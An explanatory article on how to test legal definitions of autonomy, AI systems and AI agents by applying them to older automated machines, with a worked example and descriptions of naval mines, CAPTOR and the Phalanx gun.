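# Testing legal definitions of AI autonomy against older automated systems

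## Background: why laws define autonomy

A legal definition of autonomy is the passage in a law, treaty or official directive that sets out which machines count as acting on their own. The US Department of Defense has had one for weapons since 2012. Definitions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems followed, several of which depend partly on autonomy. Companies and researchers now also write definitions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps on a user's behalf. One way to check any of these definitions is to apply it to older machines that already work without a person, such as naval mines, guns that defend ships against missiles, and software that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices move too far. This can show drafters, before a dispute reaches court, whether a definition covers machines they did not mean to regulate or misses ones they did.

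### What a definition decides

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a regulation's scope of application into what it regulates, whom, where and when. A definition of "AI system" or "autonomous weapon" settles the first of these. A company whose product falls inside the definition may have to test it, get approval for it, report accidents or keep a person supervising it, while a competitor whose product falls just outside has none of these duties under the same law.

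Small changes of wording can therefore matter a lot. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators, Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026) found drafters copying definitions from one law into another with a quite different goal, often without noticing the assumptions behind the original definition. In the United States, a poor definition has become harder to fix. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the doctrine under which courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, so Congress can no longer count on an agency to clarify a definition later.

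Definitions go wrong in a few recurring ways. Over-inclusion means covering something that the rule's purpose gives no reason to cover. For example, a park that bans "vehicles" to protect walkers also bans prams. Under-inclusion means leaving out something that the purpose gives reason to cover, as when a café bans dogs for hygiene but allows pet pigs. An unclear threshold is a quantity or degree that the definition depends on but doesn't specify. If a landlord forbids "loud" music after ten, the tenants have to guess what volume is allowed.

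Schuett traces these faults to general principles of law. Over-inclusion violates the principle of proportionality, which in the European Union limits a measure to what its objectives require. Under-inclusion makes a rule less effective. Imprecision, such as an unclear threshold, conflicts with the European principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine, which allows a court to strike down a statute if ordinary people have to guess at its meaning. Schuett finds existing definitions of AI over-inclusive and vague by these requirements, and some of them also under-inclusive. Many cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. A definition that requires a system to achieve its goals excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, although such a car is surely the one that most needs regulation.

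Whether a definition is over-inclusive or under-inclusive depends on what the rule is for, so nobody can tell from the wording alone. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, illustrate this with a yellow Labrador. A geneticist may want a definition that lists the species, the breed and the genes for coat colour, while "a dog traditionally used to retrieve shot birds" is enough for other purposes.

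### Automatic, automated and autonomous

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous", in ordinary technical usage, as points on a scale of complexity. "Automatic" refers to simple mechanical responses, such as those of a toaster or a tripwire. "Automated" refers to more complex, rule-based systems, such as a programmable thermostat. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from the code, such as a robot that has taught itself to walk. Scharre and Horowitz found no clear boundaries between these categories, and people disagree about where a given machine belongs.

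Several writers have tried to distinguish autonomous weapons from automated ones more precisely. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, bases the distinction on whether a weapon processes information. She classes an ordinary landmine as automated because it merely reacts to pressure. In her view, a mine would have autonomous capabilities if it used that pressure to calculate whether a child or a tank had set it off, and used the result to determine whether to explode. Crootof concedes that critics might call this distinction arbitrary. The criticism would have some merit, because an anti-tank mine with a spring-supported plate that gives way only under a vehicle's weight already distinguishes tanks from children.

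The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguished automatic from autonomous robots by their surroundings. He called a robot automatic if it runs a fixed sequence in a structured environment and autonomous if it uses its sensors to adjust its movements in an open one. Crootof objects that under this definition, a gun would change category when soldiers moved it to a different environment. In 2011, the British Ministry of Defence set a much higher bar for autonomy, requiring a human level of situational understanding. It classed everything below that as automated, which left almost no systems in the autonomous category.

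Lundgren and Wood give up on a sharp boundary and treat autonomy as a matter of degree. That seems right as a description of machines, but it is less useful to a court, which has to decide whether a system is autonomous or not. A statute that uses such a scale therefore needs to set a threshold.

Part of the difficulty is that "autonomy" already had other meanings. Crootof notes that a political scientist may use it to mean self-government, a philosopher moral independence, and an engineer the degree to which a machine depends on people to complete its tasks. Even the engineering sense covers several separate measures: how often the machine must contact an operator, how well it copes with uncertainty, and how freely it can change its plan. What a statute covers depends heavily on which sense it uses. Under the simplest sense that Scharre and Horowitz give, performing a task without human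 input, the law would cover even toasters. If autonomy instead means originating one's own choices, the law would cover no existing machine, on Lundgren and Wood's view.

Lawyers usually want a definition in between, tied to the harm the law addresses. For the law of armed conflict, Crootof asks whether a person must take some positive step before a weapon uses lethal force against a specific target, and she allows that other areas of law might need a different question. Scharre and Horowitz similarly argue that calling a machine autonomous means little until one names the task. A mine and a toaster are both simple devices that run unattended once set, and only the task makes the mine a matter for arms control. Most weapon definitions therefore depend on two functions, selecting a target and engaging it, which means using force against it.

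### A person in, on or out of the loop

The same literature describes human control in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person at some point before it continues. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system runs by itself and nobody can intervene.

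Scharre and Horowitz sort weapons this way by who chooses the specific target. A homing missile fired at an aircraft the pilot has picked out has a human in the loop, even though the pilot may be unable to call it back. In 2015, at least 30 countries had or were developing defences against incoming missiles and rockets, and these defences can run with a human on the loop. The human is out of the loop with the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over an area searching for enemy radars and destroys itself in the attack.

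These labels are less clear-cut in practice. Israel's Iron Dome asks an operator to approve each interception, which puts a human in the loop, but the operator has only seconds to decide, and Crootof worries that the approval amounts to a rubber stamp. She would treat a weapon as effectively autonomous unless the operator has sufficient time to judge the target, its military significance and the likely incidental harm. However, "sufficient time" is itself an unclear threshold, and Crootof accepts that it will vary with the situation.

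Many systems also let operators choose how much control to keep. The Aegis combat system on American warships has four modes, ranging from one in which an operator controls the use of lethal force to one that assumes the crew can no longer act. Crootof classes such a system as autonomous in every mode, because it keeps the capability whether or not anyone uses it. Someone concerned with how the crew uses the system on a given day would class each mode separately.

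Heather Roff, a researcher whom Conn (2016) interviewed for *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, makes a more basic complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". A person always makes the decision to deploy a weapon, so a human is always in some loop, and Roff thinks the phrase lets people who use it avoid the real difficulties.

### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to input with text. A simple chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. An AI agent, as the term is now usually used, runs the model in a loop. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, plans, calls tools, updates its memory and checks the outcome. A tool is any function outside the model that the model can call, such as a web search, a browser click or a command that runs code. According to *The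 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal or uses up its budget. An agent asked to fix a fault in a program, for example, might read the files, edit one, run the tests, find that they fail and try a different edit, without a person choosing the steps.

The difference matters to regulators because it affects how harm happens. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website. The index describes 30 products in use: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that work mainly through a browser or computer, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

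Human control over these products varies much as it does over weapons. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a range from agents that need a person to confirm each action to agents that need no confirmation. There is no agreed definition of an agent. Researchers have used the term in different ways since the 1970s, according to Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and the leading companies still emphasise different things. OpenAI's description centres on completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's centres on the model's control over its own process and tools.

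### The argument from old machines

The debate on autonomous weapons did much to establish the practice of testing definitions on existing machines. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued against "fully autonomous weapons" and cited predictions that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. By May 2014, states were in Geneva discussing a ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts specific types of weapons.

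Crootof argued that autonomous weapons already existed. She defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can independently select and engage targets based on gathered information and preprogrammed constraints, then applied this definition to weapons in use. The Harpy, Aegis and a Russian-designed sea mine that releases a torpedo when a ship passes all met it. She concluded that such weapons cannot be unlawful as a class, since armed forces use some of them lawfully, and that states will be reluctant to ban weapons they already own and value.

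The first conclusion counts only against the claim that every such weapon is unlawful. According to Scharre and Horowitz, states have mostly used these systems to protect crewed vehicles and bases against missiles, rockets and aircraft, with a person watching who can shut the system down. That record is of little help in judging a weapon that seeks out and attacks people in a city.

Scharre and Horowitz, writing in the same year, reasoned in the opposite direction. They started from the common view that autonomous weapons, "whatever they are defined to be", generally do not exist yet, and inferred that a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. They worried mainly about homing munitions, which have been in use since a German torpedo of the Second World War. If homing in on a ship counts as selecting it, autonomous weapons are more than seventy years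 old and people debating them have missed whatever is new. They therefore proposed reserving the term for weapons meant to engage specific targets that no person has decided on.

The two sides differ less than this suggests, since both class the Harpy as autonomous. They disagree about what to do when a definition includes a familiar machine. Crootof drops the belief that autonomous weapons lie in the future, while Scharre and Horowitz reject the definition. Lundgren and Wood agree with Crootof at least on method, holding that nobody should write a definition to guarantee that the thing defined does not yet exist.

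Whether a legal definition should cover a machine depends on the purpose of the rule, not on the machine's age. Anti-personnel landmines are old too, and most states have banned them by treaty. Older machines are useful test cases because they act without a person, so they test the exact words in dispute. Their behaviour and accidents are on record, so no one has to guess about future technology. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Schuett quotes, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". Few people call these older machines AI, so the label does not prejudge whether a definition should cover them.

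For some years, participants in the debate used little of this evidence. Conn reports that delegates in Geneva usually mentioned only two or three deployed weapons. When the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for more data, Roff compiled a database of 284 systems and coded each for about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, homing and target identification.

Four groups of definitions can now be tested in the same way. The Pentagon's, first issued in 2012 and reworded in 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The CCW text describes lethal autonomous weapon systems and appears in a report that the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair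 called it a "working characterization". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI system, which the EU's AI Act largely shares, depends on whether a machine infers from its input how to produce outputs. Definitions of AI agents are the least settled. Companies and researchers each use their own, and the AI Act contains none.

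## How to run the test

The test compares two answers about the same machine: whether the words of a definition cover it, and whether the purpose of the rule gives a reason to cover it. Computer scientists have used an informal version. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions of a software agent and asked whether several of them would let in a payroll program. For a legal definition, the full procedure has seven steps:

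1. Collect the operative words, together with any exclusions, recitals and official guidance.
2. Split the words into elements and mark the connectors, such as "and", "or", "can" and "designed to".
3. Choose the machines and fix the operating mode of each. A machine in one stated mode is a test case.
4. Write down the intended answer for each test case, with the reason.
5. Apply each element and record a verdict: covered, not covered, or cannot be settled from the text.
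6. Compare the verdict with the intended answer.
7. Change one fact at a time to find where the verdict flips.

### Why every definition makes some errors

Some mismatches are unavoidable. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even when it serves its purpose badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits plenty of reckless adults. An official who judged each applicant's sense of responsibility could avoid both errors, but the age limit would then be only a rule of thumb. Schauer adds that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fail in a situation its drafters didn't foresee.

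One wrong verdict is therefore not enough reason to reject a definition. In a review of Schauer's *Playing by the Rules*, DeCew explains that over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules are not defective on Schauer's account. A counterexample raises the question of whether to keep or revise the rule. A drafter also cannot be certain from a wrong verdict what a court will do. Schauer thinks that rules have presumptive force in the legal systems we know best, so judges normally follow the words but can sometimes depart from them.

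Schuett sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It must not be over-inclusive, under-inclusive or imprecise, and it must be understandable, so that people without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle. It should also be practicable and flexible, which Schuett treats as good legislative practice. A definition is practicable if a court can decide each element with little effort, from information it typically has. Schuett's example of an impracticable criterion is the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation, because no court could stage one for every case. A definition is flexible if it can accommodate technical progress. Schuett warns that the list draws only on EU and US law and is probably incomplete.

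The tester compares each verdict with the intended answer to measure over-inclusion and under-inclusion. An unsettled verdict suggests that the definition is imprecise. If deciding an element requires an engineer or the manufacturer's source code, ordinary people and courts will struggle to apply it. To check flexibility, the tester adds a recent system that the rule is plainly meant to cover as a control case.

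### Collecting the words and splitting them up

A law's definition of AI rarely determines the law's scope on its own. Cavello and colleagues note that other terms, such as "deployer" or "high-risk system", are often as important. Schuett found an extreme case in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, where the definition of AI was an "empty shell" because two annexes, one of technical approaches and one of high-risk applications, determined what the law would regulate. Anyone who tested only the definition would have reported far more over-inclusion than the whole draft contained.

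Exclusions are as binding as the definition. Recitals (the opening paragraphs that set out the reasons for an EU law) and official guidance have less force. They can help a court choose between two readings of the text but cannot replace it. The tester should record which verdicts depend on guidance, because an agency can usually rewrite its guidance without going back to the legislature.

A US defence act of 2018, which Cavello and colleagues reproduce, shows why it matters whether a definition uses "and" or "or". It lists five descriptions of artificial intelligence, and matching any one is enough. The first covers systems that work in changing, unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or that get better at a task by learning from data. A machine that never learns can therefore qualify, and so can a learning machine that people watch constantly. Neither would meet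 this description if the "or" were an "and". It is also unclear how much oversight counts as "significant". The list opens with "includes", where many definitions have "means", so it leaves room for systems that match none of the five descriptions.

### What a machine can do and how it is used

Many machines behave differently in different settings, so a verdict is meaningful only for a stated mode and place. Franklin and Graesser point out that, under their definition, a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. The tester should write down which functions the operator has switched on and what people do while the machine runs.

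This raises a choice between judging what the machine can do and judging what it does in that mode. Sometimes a word in the legal text, such as "can" or "used", settles the choice. Blackman (2010), in *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code*, quotes a statutory definition of "vehicle" that includes both, covering anything "used, or capable of being used" for transport on land. Blackman finds that a baby carriage, a horse and buggy, a skateboard and a wheelchair are all vehicles under this definition.

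Capability is easier to inspect in advance of deployment, and an operator cannot escape a rule based on it by changing a setting on the day of the inspection. Lundgren and Wood add that if a definition depends on the purpose of each deployment, an armed drone stops being a weapon whenever it is used only to observe.

A rule based on use is closer to the harm than one based on capability, and it leaves alone an owner who never switches on the dangerous function. A rule based on capability can also reach much too far. A 1991 American law on automated telephone calls defines an automatic dialling system by its "capacity" to produce or store numbers with a random or sequential number generator and to dial them. In 2015, the Federal Communications Commission read "capacity" to include what a device could do after a change of software. A federal appeals court rejected this reading in 2018 because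 any smartphone can download an app, so a law aimed at telemarketers would have reached hundreds of millions of ordinary callers. A second appeals court then limited "capacity" to functions a device already has, whether or not the caller used them, so a feature that only needs switching on counts but one that needs new software does not.

For any definition containing "can" or "capable of", a workable default is to count what a system could do after a change of settings, but not what would require reprogramming. If a weapon's crew could turn off human approval at a console, the definition would cover the weapon with approval on or off. If removing approval meant rewriting the program, the definition would cover the weapon only after the rewrite. Where the text doesn't indicate whether capability or use matters, the tester should record a separate verdict for each.

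### Writing down the intended answer

The intended answer comes from the rule's purpose, and legal philosophers disagree about how much purpose should count. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) describes followers of H. L. A. Hart, who hold that a rule's text is at least sometimes enough to determine whether it covers a case, and those who side with Lon Fuller, who think nobody can understand a rule without its purpose. The test can stay neutral by recording what the text covers and what the purpose requires in separate columns.

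Keeping the columns separate takes discipline. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* reports an experiment in which participants compared pairs of possible vehicles. Depending on the condition, they picked the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of a sign reading "no vehicles in the park", or the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the wording of the rule and the intention behind it influenced what people judged to be a violation. A tester will probably be influenced by both too, and read the words a little more broadly when a machine seems dangerous. Writing the intended answers first helps, as does having a second person record the verdicts.

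People may disagree about a law's purpose. *Purposes in Law and in Life* (de Almeida, Knobe and colleagues, 2022) notes that legal philosophers have argued a good deal over how to decide what a rule is for. The tester should therefore quote the passage that states the purpose, such as a recital, and run the test twice if a law has two conflicting purposes. Each intended answer also needs a reason that other people can check. For example, "Product-safety law already deals with faulty toasters" is a better reason than "A toaster is obviously not AI."

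### Recording verdicts and changing facts

The tester has to read each word of the definition the same way for every machine. If measuring a temperature counts as sensing, so should detecting pressure on a switch. A court eventually has to answer yes or no, but a drafter also needs to know which cases the text doesn't settle, so the test allows a third verdict for those cases.

Drafters sometimes leave a question open on purpose. Schauer contrasts a police officer who may ticket only people driving faster than 55 miles per hour with one who is told to "ensure safe driving" and must work out what is safe. Schuett accepts that courts can deal with some imprecision, but argues that vagueness is a matter of degree and that passing the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it.

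Over-inclusion and under-inclusion may not be equally serious. Schauer observes that admitting a well-behaved guide dog to a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" rule seems to assert less authority than extending the rule to bears and pigs. If so, courts will correct over-inclusion more readily than under-inclusion, and machines that a definition leaves out may stay out until the legislature amends it. Schauer cautions that this reasoning assumes a particular view about whether officials do more harm by overusing their power or by failing to use it. The raw number of errors means little, because adding more thermostats to the table can raise it.

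Lawyers have long tested rules by changing one fact at a time. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) describes the long series of variations that followed Hart's 1958 hypothetical, including a military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial, an ambulance and a wheelchair. Franklin and Graesser do something similar with software. By their definition, a spell checker attached to a word processor is typically not an agent, but one that watches the user type and corrects errors on the fly might be. The task is the same in both cases, so the difference must be how continuously the program runs and responds.

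### A worked example

Suppose a legislature defines an autonomous system as "a system that senses its surroundings and acts towards a goal without human intervention". Operators must register every such system and pay for the damage it causes. The law's stated purpose is to let victims hold someone responsible for serious injury or financial loss when a machine has chosen what to do. Under an official note, "surroundings" include data a system receives from outside. The law has no exclusions.

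To meet the definition, a machine must sense its surroundings, act towards a goal, and do both without human intervention. The definition uses "senses" and "acts" without "can", so the tester judges what each machine does in its stated mode. It does not specify when human intervention must stop. If setting up a machine counted as intervention, the definition would cover almost nothing, since somebody has to install a thermostat or lay a mine. The verdicts below therefore assume that the requirement applies once the machine is running.

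Four test cases are enough to show the method. The intended answers are as follows:

- A household thermostat, set to 20 degrees and left to run the heating, should not be covered. Its mistakes cost little, and the household knows who owns it.
- A contact mine, armed and moored in a strait, should be covered. It can sink a ship long after the people who laid it have gone, and the survivors may have no idea whose mine it was.
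- A stock exchange's circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, should not be covered. Investors know which exchange runs it, and a financial regulator already supervises the exchange.
- A language-model agent that searches shops, picks a product and asks its user to approve each purchase should be covered. The agent chooses the seller, and the user may approve a fraudulent shop without examining it. Schuett draws a similar line between an assistant that reminds people of birthdays and one that can buy products, which may require some consumer protection. This agent is the modern control case.

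The thermostat satisfies every element. It even counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's stricter definition. A textbook chapter, *Agents Situated in Environments*, supports the view that a thermostat has goals, because it treats the thermostat's preferences as built in and holds that an agent need not know its preferences explicitly. On the same reading, the mine has a goal, because its designers built it to sink ships. It senses a hull by touch. This definition does not require information processing, so the mine can satisfy it even if, as Crootof would say, such a device merely reacts. The circuit breaker senses prices, given the official note, and acts to calm the market.

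The purchasing agent is harder to classify because the definition does not specify how much human involvement excludes a system. The agent searches and compares without help, which is already acting towards a goal, but it cannot buy anything until the user agrees.

| Test case and mode | Intended answer | Senses surroundings | Acts towards a goal | Without human intervention | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
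| Thermostat, running the heating | Not covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered | Over-inclusion |
| Contact mine, armed | Covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered | Match |
| Circuit breaker, automatic | Not covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered | Over-inclusion |
| Purchasing agent, approval for each purchase | Covered | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Cannot be settled | Unclear threshold |

The count is two over-inclusions, no under-inclusions, one unclear threshold and one match. But if a court held that any approval counts as intervention, the agent would fall outside the law and become an under-inclusion.

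Changing one fact at a time helps to find where the definition becomes unclear. It clearly covers the agent if the agent buys without asking, and clearly doesn't if the user has to approve every search and click. The answer changes somewhere between those settings, and a drafter could ask whether approving a weekly budget, for example, should be enough to put the agent outside the definition.

For the thermostat, the useful change is to move it from a living room to an incubator for premature babies. The intended answer becomes "covered", because a fault could now kill a baby. The verdict under the definition stays the same, because the definition has no element about harm, even though the law's purpose depends on serious harm.

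Deleting the official note affects two rows. Without it, a court might limit "surroundings" to physical ones. The definition would then exclude the circuit breaker, as intended, but it would also exclude the purchasing agent, which it should cover.

Borrowing a stricter definition would not necessarily help either. Franklin and Graesser also require that a system's actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets this condition because the heating it controls warms the air it measures, but a contact mine does not because it senses nothing after it explodes. Adding the condition would keep the thermostat and drop the mine, which is the reverse of what this law needs.

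### How the test goes wrong

A tester who copies out only the law's definition, and not its exemptions, could get the wrong result from the same four machines. For example, if the law also exempted systems supervised by a financial regulator, the circuit breaker would fall outside the law. That would leave one over-inclusion, but this tester would still report two.

The law's purpose gives a good reason to cover the mine, so its inclusion is not an error, even though mines are old and simple and nobody had them in mind. A drafter who changed the definition to exclude it would exempt the machine in the table most likely to kill someone.

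Testing a product name can give an unclear answer because one product can run in different modes. A company might sell the same shopping agent with approval switched on or off, and the verdict is certain only when approval is off. Someone who asks whether the law covers "the shopping agent" will get an answer that depends on which setting they imagine. The next software update may also change the answer, and stating the mode would make that change easy to notice.

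The most damaging mistake is to choose the intended answer after seeing the verdict. If the definition turns out to cover thermostats, a tester who likes it can decide that thermostats need registering after all, and no definition can fail a test run that way. A tester who dislikes the definition can likewise change the intended answer to make it fail. The choice of machines can also bias the test. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition they collected came from the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that this was certainly true of their own. A definition will pass if its author tests it only on those examples. Testers should therefore write down and date the intended answers before reaching any verdicts, and someone who did not draft the definition should choose at least some of the test cases.

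## The weapons used as test cases

The test cases are eight weapons: the contact mine, the influence mine, the CAPTOR mine, the Phalanx gun, the Aegis combat system, the Harpy loitering munition, the HARM missile and the V2U drone. The first six are decades old and can attack a target that no person individually chose. HARM provides a contrast because its crew chooses the target before firing. The V2U is the modern control case.

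Armed forces use the term "detect-to-engage sequence" for the steps from first sensing a possible target to attacking it. People do much of the work before the sequence starts. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people usually assume these weapons do not define their own sets of targets. Operators choose a category, such as a type of enemy vehicle, and the weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of that category, called the target profile. The profile can be as detailed as a library of radar signals or as crude as a range of speeds, and the simplest mines have none.

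### How common such weapons are

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the fullest public survey of military systems with automatic functions. Based on a year of data collection, it found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences. Two years earlier, Scharre and Horowitz had put the number at 30 or more. The difference probably reflects what each study counted more than new purchases, since SIPRI's map of these countries also includes "semi-automatic" systems.

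Other types were much rarer. The survey found 17 models of active protection system, which shoots down rockets and missiles aimed at an armoured vehicle, and only seven of them were in use. It also found three models of robotic sentry gun. Four loitering munitions in service, all Israeli, could find and attack targets without a person after launch. Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons known to do this. The United States, Germany and Britain had each started and cancelled similar projects. One was the American LOCAAS, which could search about 160 square kilometres for missile launchers. Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too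 high.

Engineers built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that radars had improved since then but the operating principle had not changed. Software that recognises targets automatically dates from the 1970s. In 2017 it still performed much worse in cluttered surroundings or bad weather, and machine learning in weapons was experimental. The older weapons below therefore follow rules that people wrote in advance, and they do not change those rules through experience.

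### Contact mines

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. David Bushnell built the first successful one in 1776 from a wooden keg of gunpowder with a primitive fuse, according to the National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000). The test case is a version with chemical horns, a design from 1866, and an anchor that holds it in place below the surface.

The horns are metal spikes on the mine's case, each containing a glass tube of liquid. When a hull strikes a horn, the glass breaks and the liquid runs between the electrodes of a battery, which then produces the current that sets off the explosive. The battery is dead until the hull strikes, so the mine detects the ship and gets the power to fire from the same impact.

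The U.S. Navy's *Mine Warfare* (1996), a doctrine manual issued jointly with the Marine Corps, describes three other triggers. In an inertial switch, a knock or tilt swings a hanging contact against a fixed one. In a switch horn, the ship drives a spike into the other terminal of the circuit. The galvanic type has a copper antenna, which generates a current through the seawater when it touches a steel hull. It is slightly selective, since a bare wooden hull would presumably not produce the current, but this selectivity comes from the chemistry of the metals. None of the four mechanisms compares a signal with a stored profile.

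People make all the decisions about a naval mine before a ship arrives. Planners choose where to lay the mines, how many to lay and how deep they should float. Once armed, a mine can explode without further human action, and nobody can stop it from exploding when a ferry approaches. Nothing in its design ends the danger after a set time. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) notes that the drafters of the 1907 treaty on naval mines distinguished them from torpedoes partly because an anchored mine stayed dangerous indefinitely.

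Old contact mines remain in use because they are cheap and still work. According to the U.S. Navy manual, more than 90 percent of the mines that communist forces laid in the Korean War were moored contact mines designed in the early 1900s. Iraq laid similar mines in the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991, along with much more modern types.

### Influence mines with ship counters

An influence mine has sensors that detect a ship's effects on the surrounding water and seabed, so it can explode while the ship is still some distance away. The test case is a seabed mine with magnetic and acoustic sensors and a ship counter.

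A steel ship disturbs the earth's magnetic field as it passes. Older magnetic mines detect this with a balanced needle that pivots until it closes a circuit, and later ones generate an electrical signal when the field changes at a set rate. Acoustic mechanisms use underwater microphones that respond to the frequency, loudness and duration of propeller and engine noise. Some mines also measure vibration through the seabed or the drop in pressure beneath a moving hull. Waves can disturb a pressure sensor, so designers pair it with another kind of sensor.

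The mine then checks whether the signal fits its settings. The U.S. Navy manual describes this step as determining whether "a valid target" produced the signal, and gives an enemy vessel of a given size as an example. In practice, the mechanism measures physical effects. The minefield planner chooses how strong an effect must be and how long it must last. In a mine with several sensors, each must receive the right signal within a set period. A mine might not respond to a fishing boat, for example, because the boat's magnetic effect is too weak. The check cannot distinguish ships by country unless a country's ships have a distinctive signature.

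Some mines use more specific profiles. According to the National Research Council, sensors can distinguish between types of vessel, and an Italian mine, the Seppia, can select targets and reject the false signals that minesweepers produce. The blog Naval Gazing (2017), a much weaker source, reports that some Soviet and Russian mines fire only at the sound of one gas turbine, the LM-2500, which is standard on American surface warships. If so, a civilian ship with the same engine would presumably set one off too.

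A ship counter lets a chosen number of valid ships pass before the mine fires. If the planner sets the counter to three, the first two ships that meet the mine's settings reduce it to one, which leaves the mine ready to fire, and the third sets it off. The counter is meant to make clearance harder, because a minesweeper can pass over a mine several times without exploding it and wrongly conclude that the channel is safe. The counter does not compare the ships, so if two warships pass first and a freighter third, and all three meet the settings, the mine hits the freighter.

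Several timers complicate the sequence further:

- An arming delay keeps the mine inactive after laying, commonly for anything from several minutes to a year.
- Some mines need a second "look" at a ship, which must come within a set interval of the first.
- A dormant period between counts stops one pass of a minesweeper from using up more than one count.
- A probability actuator, which can replace the ship counter, switches the mine on for only some of the time, so whether it responds to a given ship depends on when the ship arrives.

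Some influence mines also switch themselves off. The mines that American aircraft dropped in the approaches to Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam in 1972 each had a timer that made them inert after a set period. When clearance began in earnest the next year, most of the mines from that campaign had already blown themselves up or gone inert.

A planner can therefore know how long a minefield can stay active without knowing which ship it will hit or when. Another type of mine gives people more control, since operators on shore track ships and fire it through a cable. Some of these cable-controlled mines have a switch that turns them into ordinary influence mines. The mine used as the test case has no cable or radio link, so nobody can stop it from a distance.

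### The CAPTOR mine

CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was an anti-submarine mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979 and has since retired. It was anchored in deep water and held a Mark 46 torpedo inside a capsule.

Work describes how the mine operated after a crew laid and activated it. Its upward-looking sonar monitored the water above, ignoring surface ships and responding only to the acoustic signature of a submarine. When the mine detected a submarine, it released its torpedo, which homed in on the target. No person approved the release or watched the attack. According to the National Research Council, the mine had both passive sensors, which only receive sound, and active sensors, which send out a pulse and detect the echo.

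It is less clear how well CAPTOR could tell one submarine from another. Nasu and Letts describe the torpedo as targeting "a hostile submarine" once the mine detected its acoustic signature, which could imply that the mine recognised an enemy. Work, however, says the risk to friendly submarines was low because their crews would know where the minefields were and keep away. That precaution would hardly have been necessary if the sonar could reliably recognise friendly submarines. The safest reading is that CAPTOR distinguished submarines from surface ships, and that people provided much of the remaining protection by choosing where to lay the mines and telling their own side.

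CAPTOR also differs from other mines in that, after detection, it releases a torpedo that follows the target. An ordinary mine explodes where it lies, so its planners know where the attack will take place even if they don't know the victim. Scharre and Horowitz leave ordinary mines out of their discussion of autonomous weapons, but they treat encapsulated torpedoes as a special case because of this greater freedom of movement.

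Russia and China still had a similar mine, the PMK-2, in service in 2015. Marine Technology News describes a planned American successor, Hammerhead, that would carry a newer torpedo and be laid in secret by an uncrewed submarine.

### Phalanx in automatic mode

Phalanx is a short-range, radar-guided gun, a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past its longer-range weapons. It went into production in 1978 and into service in 1980, according to Sari, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it.

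In automatic mode, the gun's radar detects objects, and the control system uses successive measurements to work out whether each one is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at an object that is heading for the ship at a speed between two preset limits, which the crew can adjust. It does not fire at a fast missile whose path is well wide of the ship, or at an aircraft flying straight at the ship below the lower speed limit.

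This target profile describes an object's motion but not what the object is. Many larger air defence systems also send a radio query to an approaching aircraft to see whether it answers as a friend. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that this equipment is uncommon on short-range guns of this type. Even where it is fitted, it can positively identify only friends, because an aircraft that fails to answer might be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken transmitter.

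When several objects qualify as targets, guns of this kind generally engage the one that most imminently threatens the ship. After firing, Phalanx assesses whether it has destroyed the target. The gun carries out search, detection, evaluation, tracking, firing and assessment without operator input.

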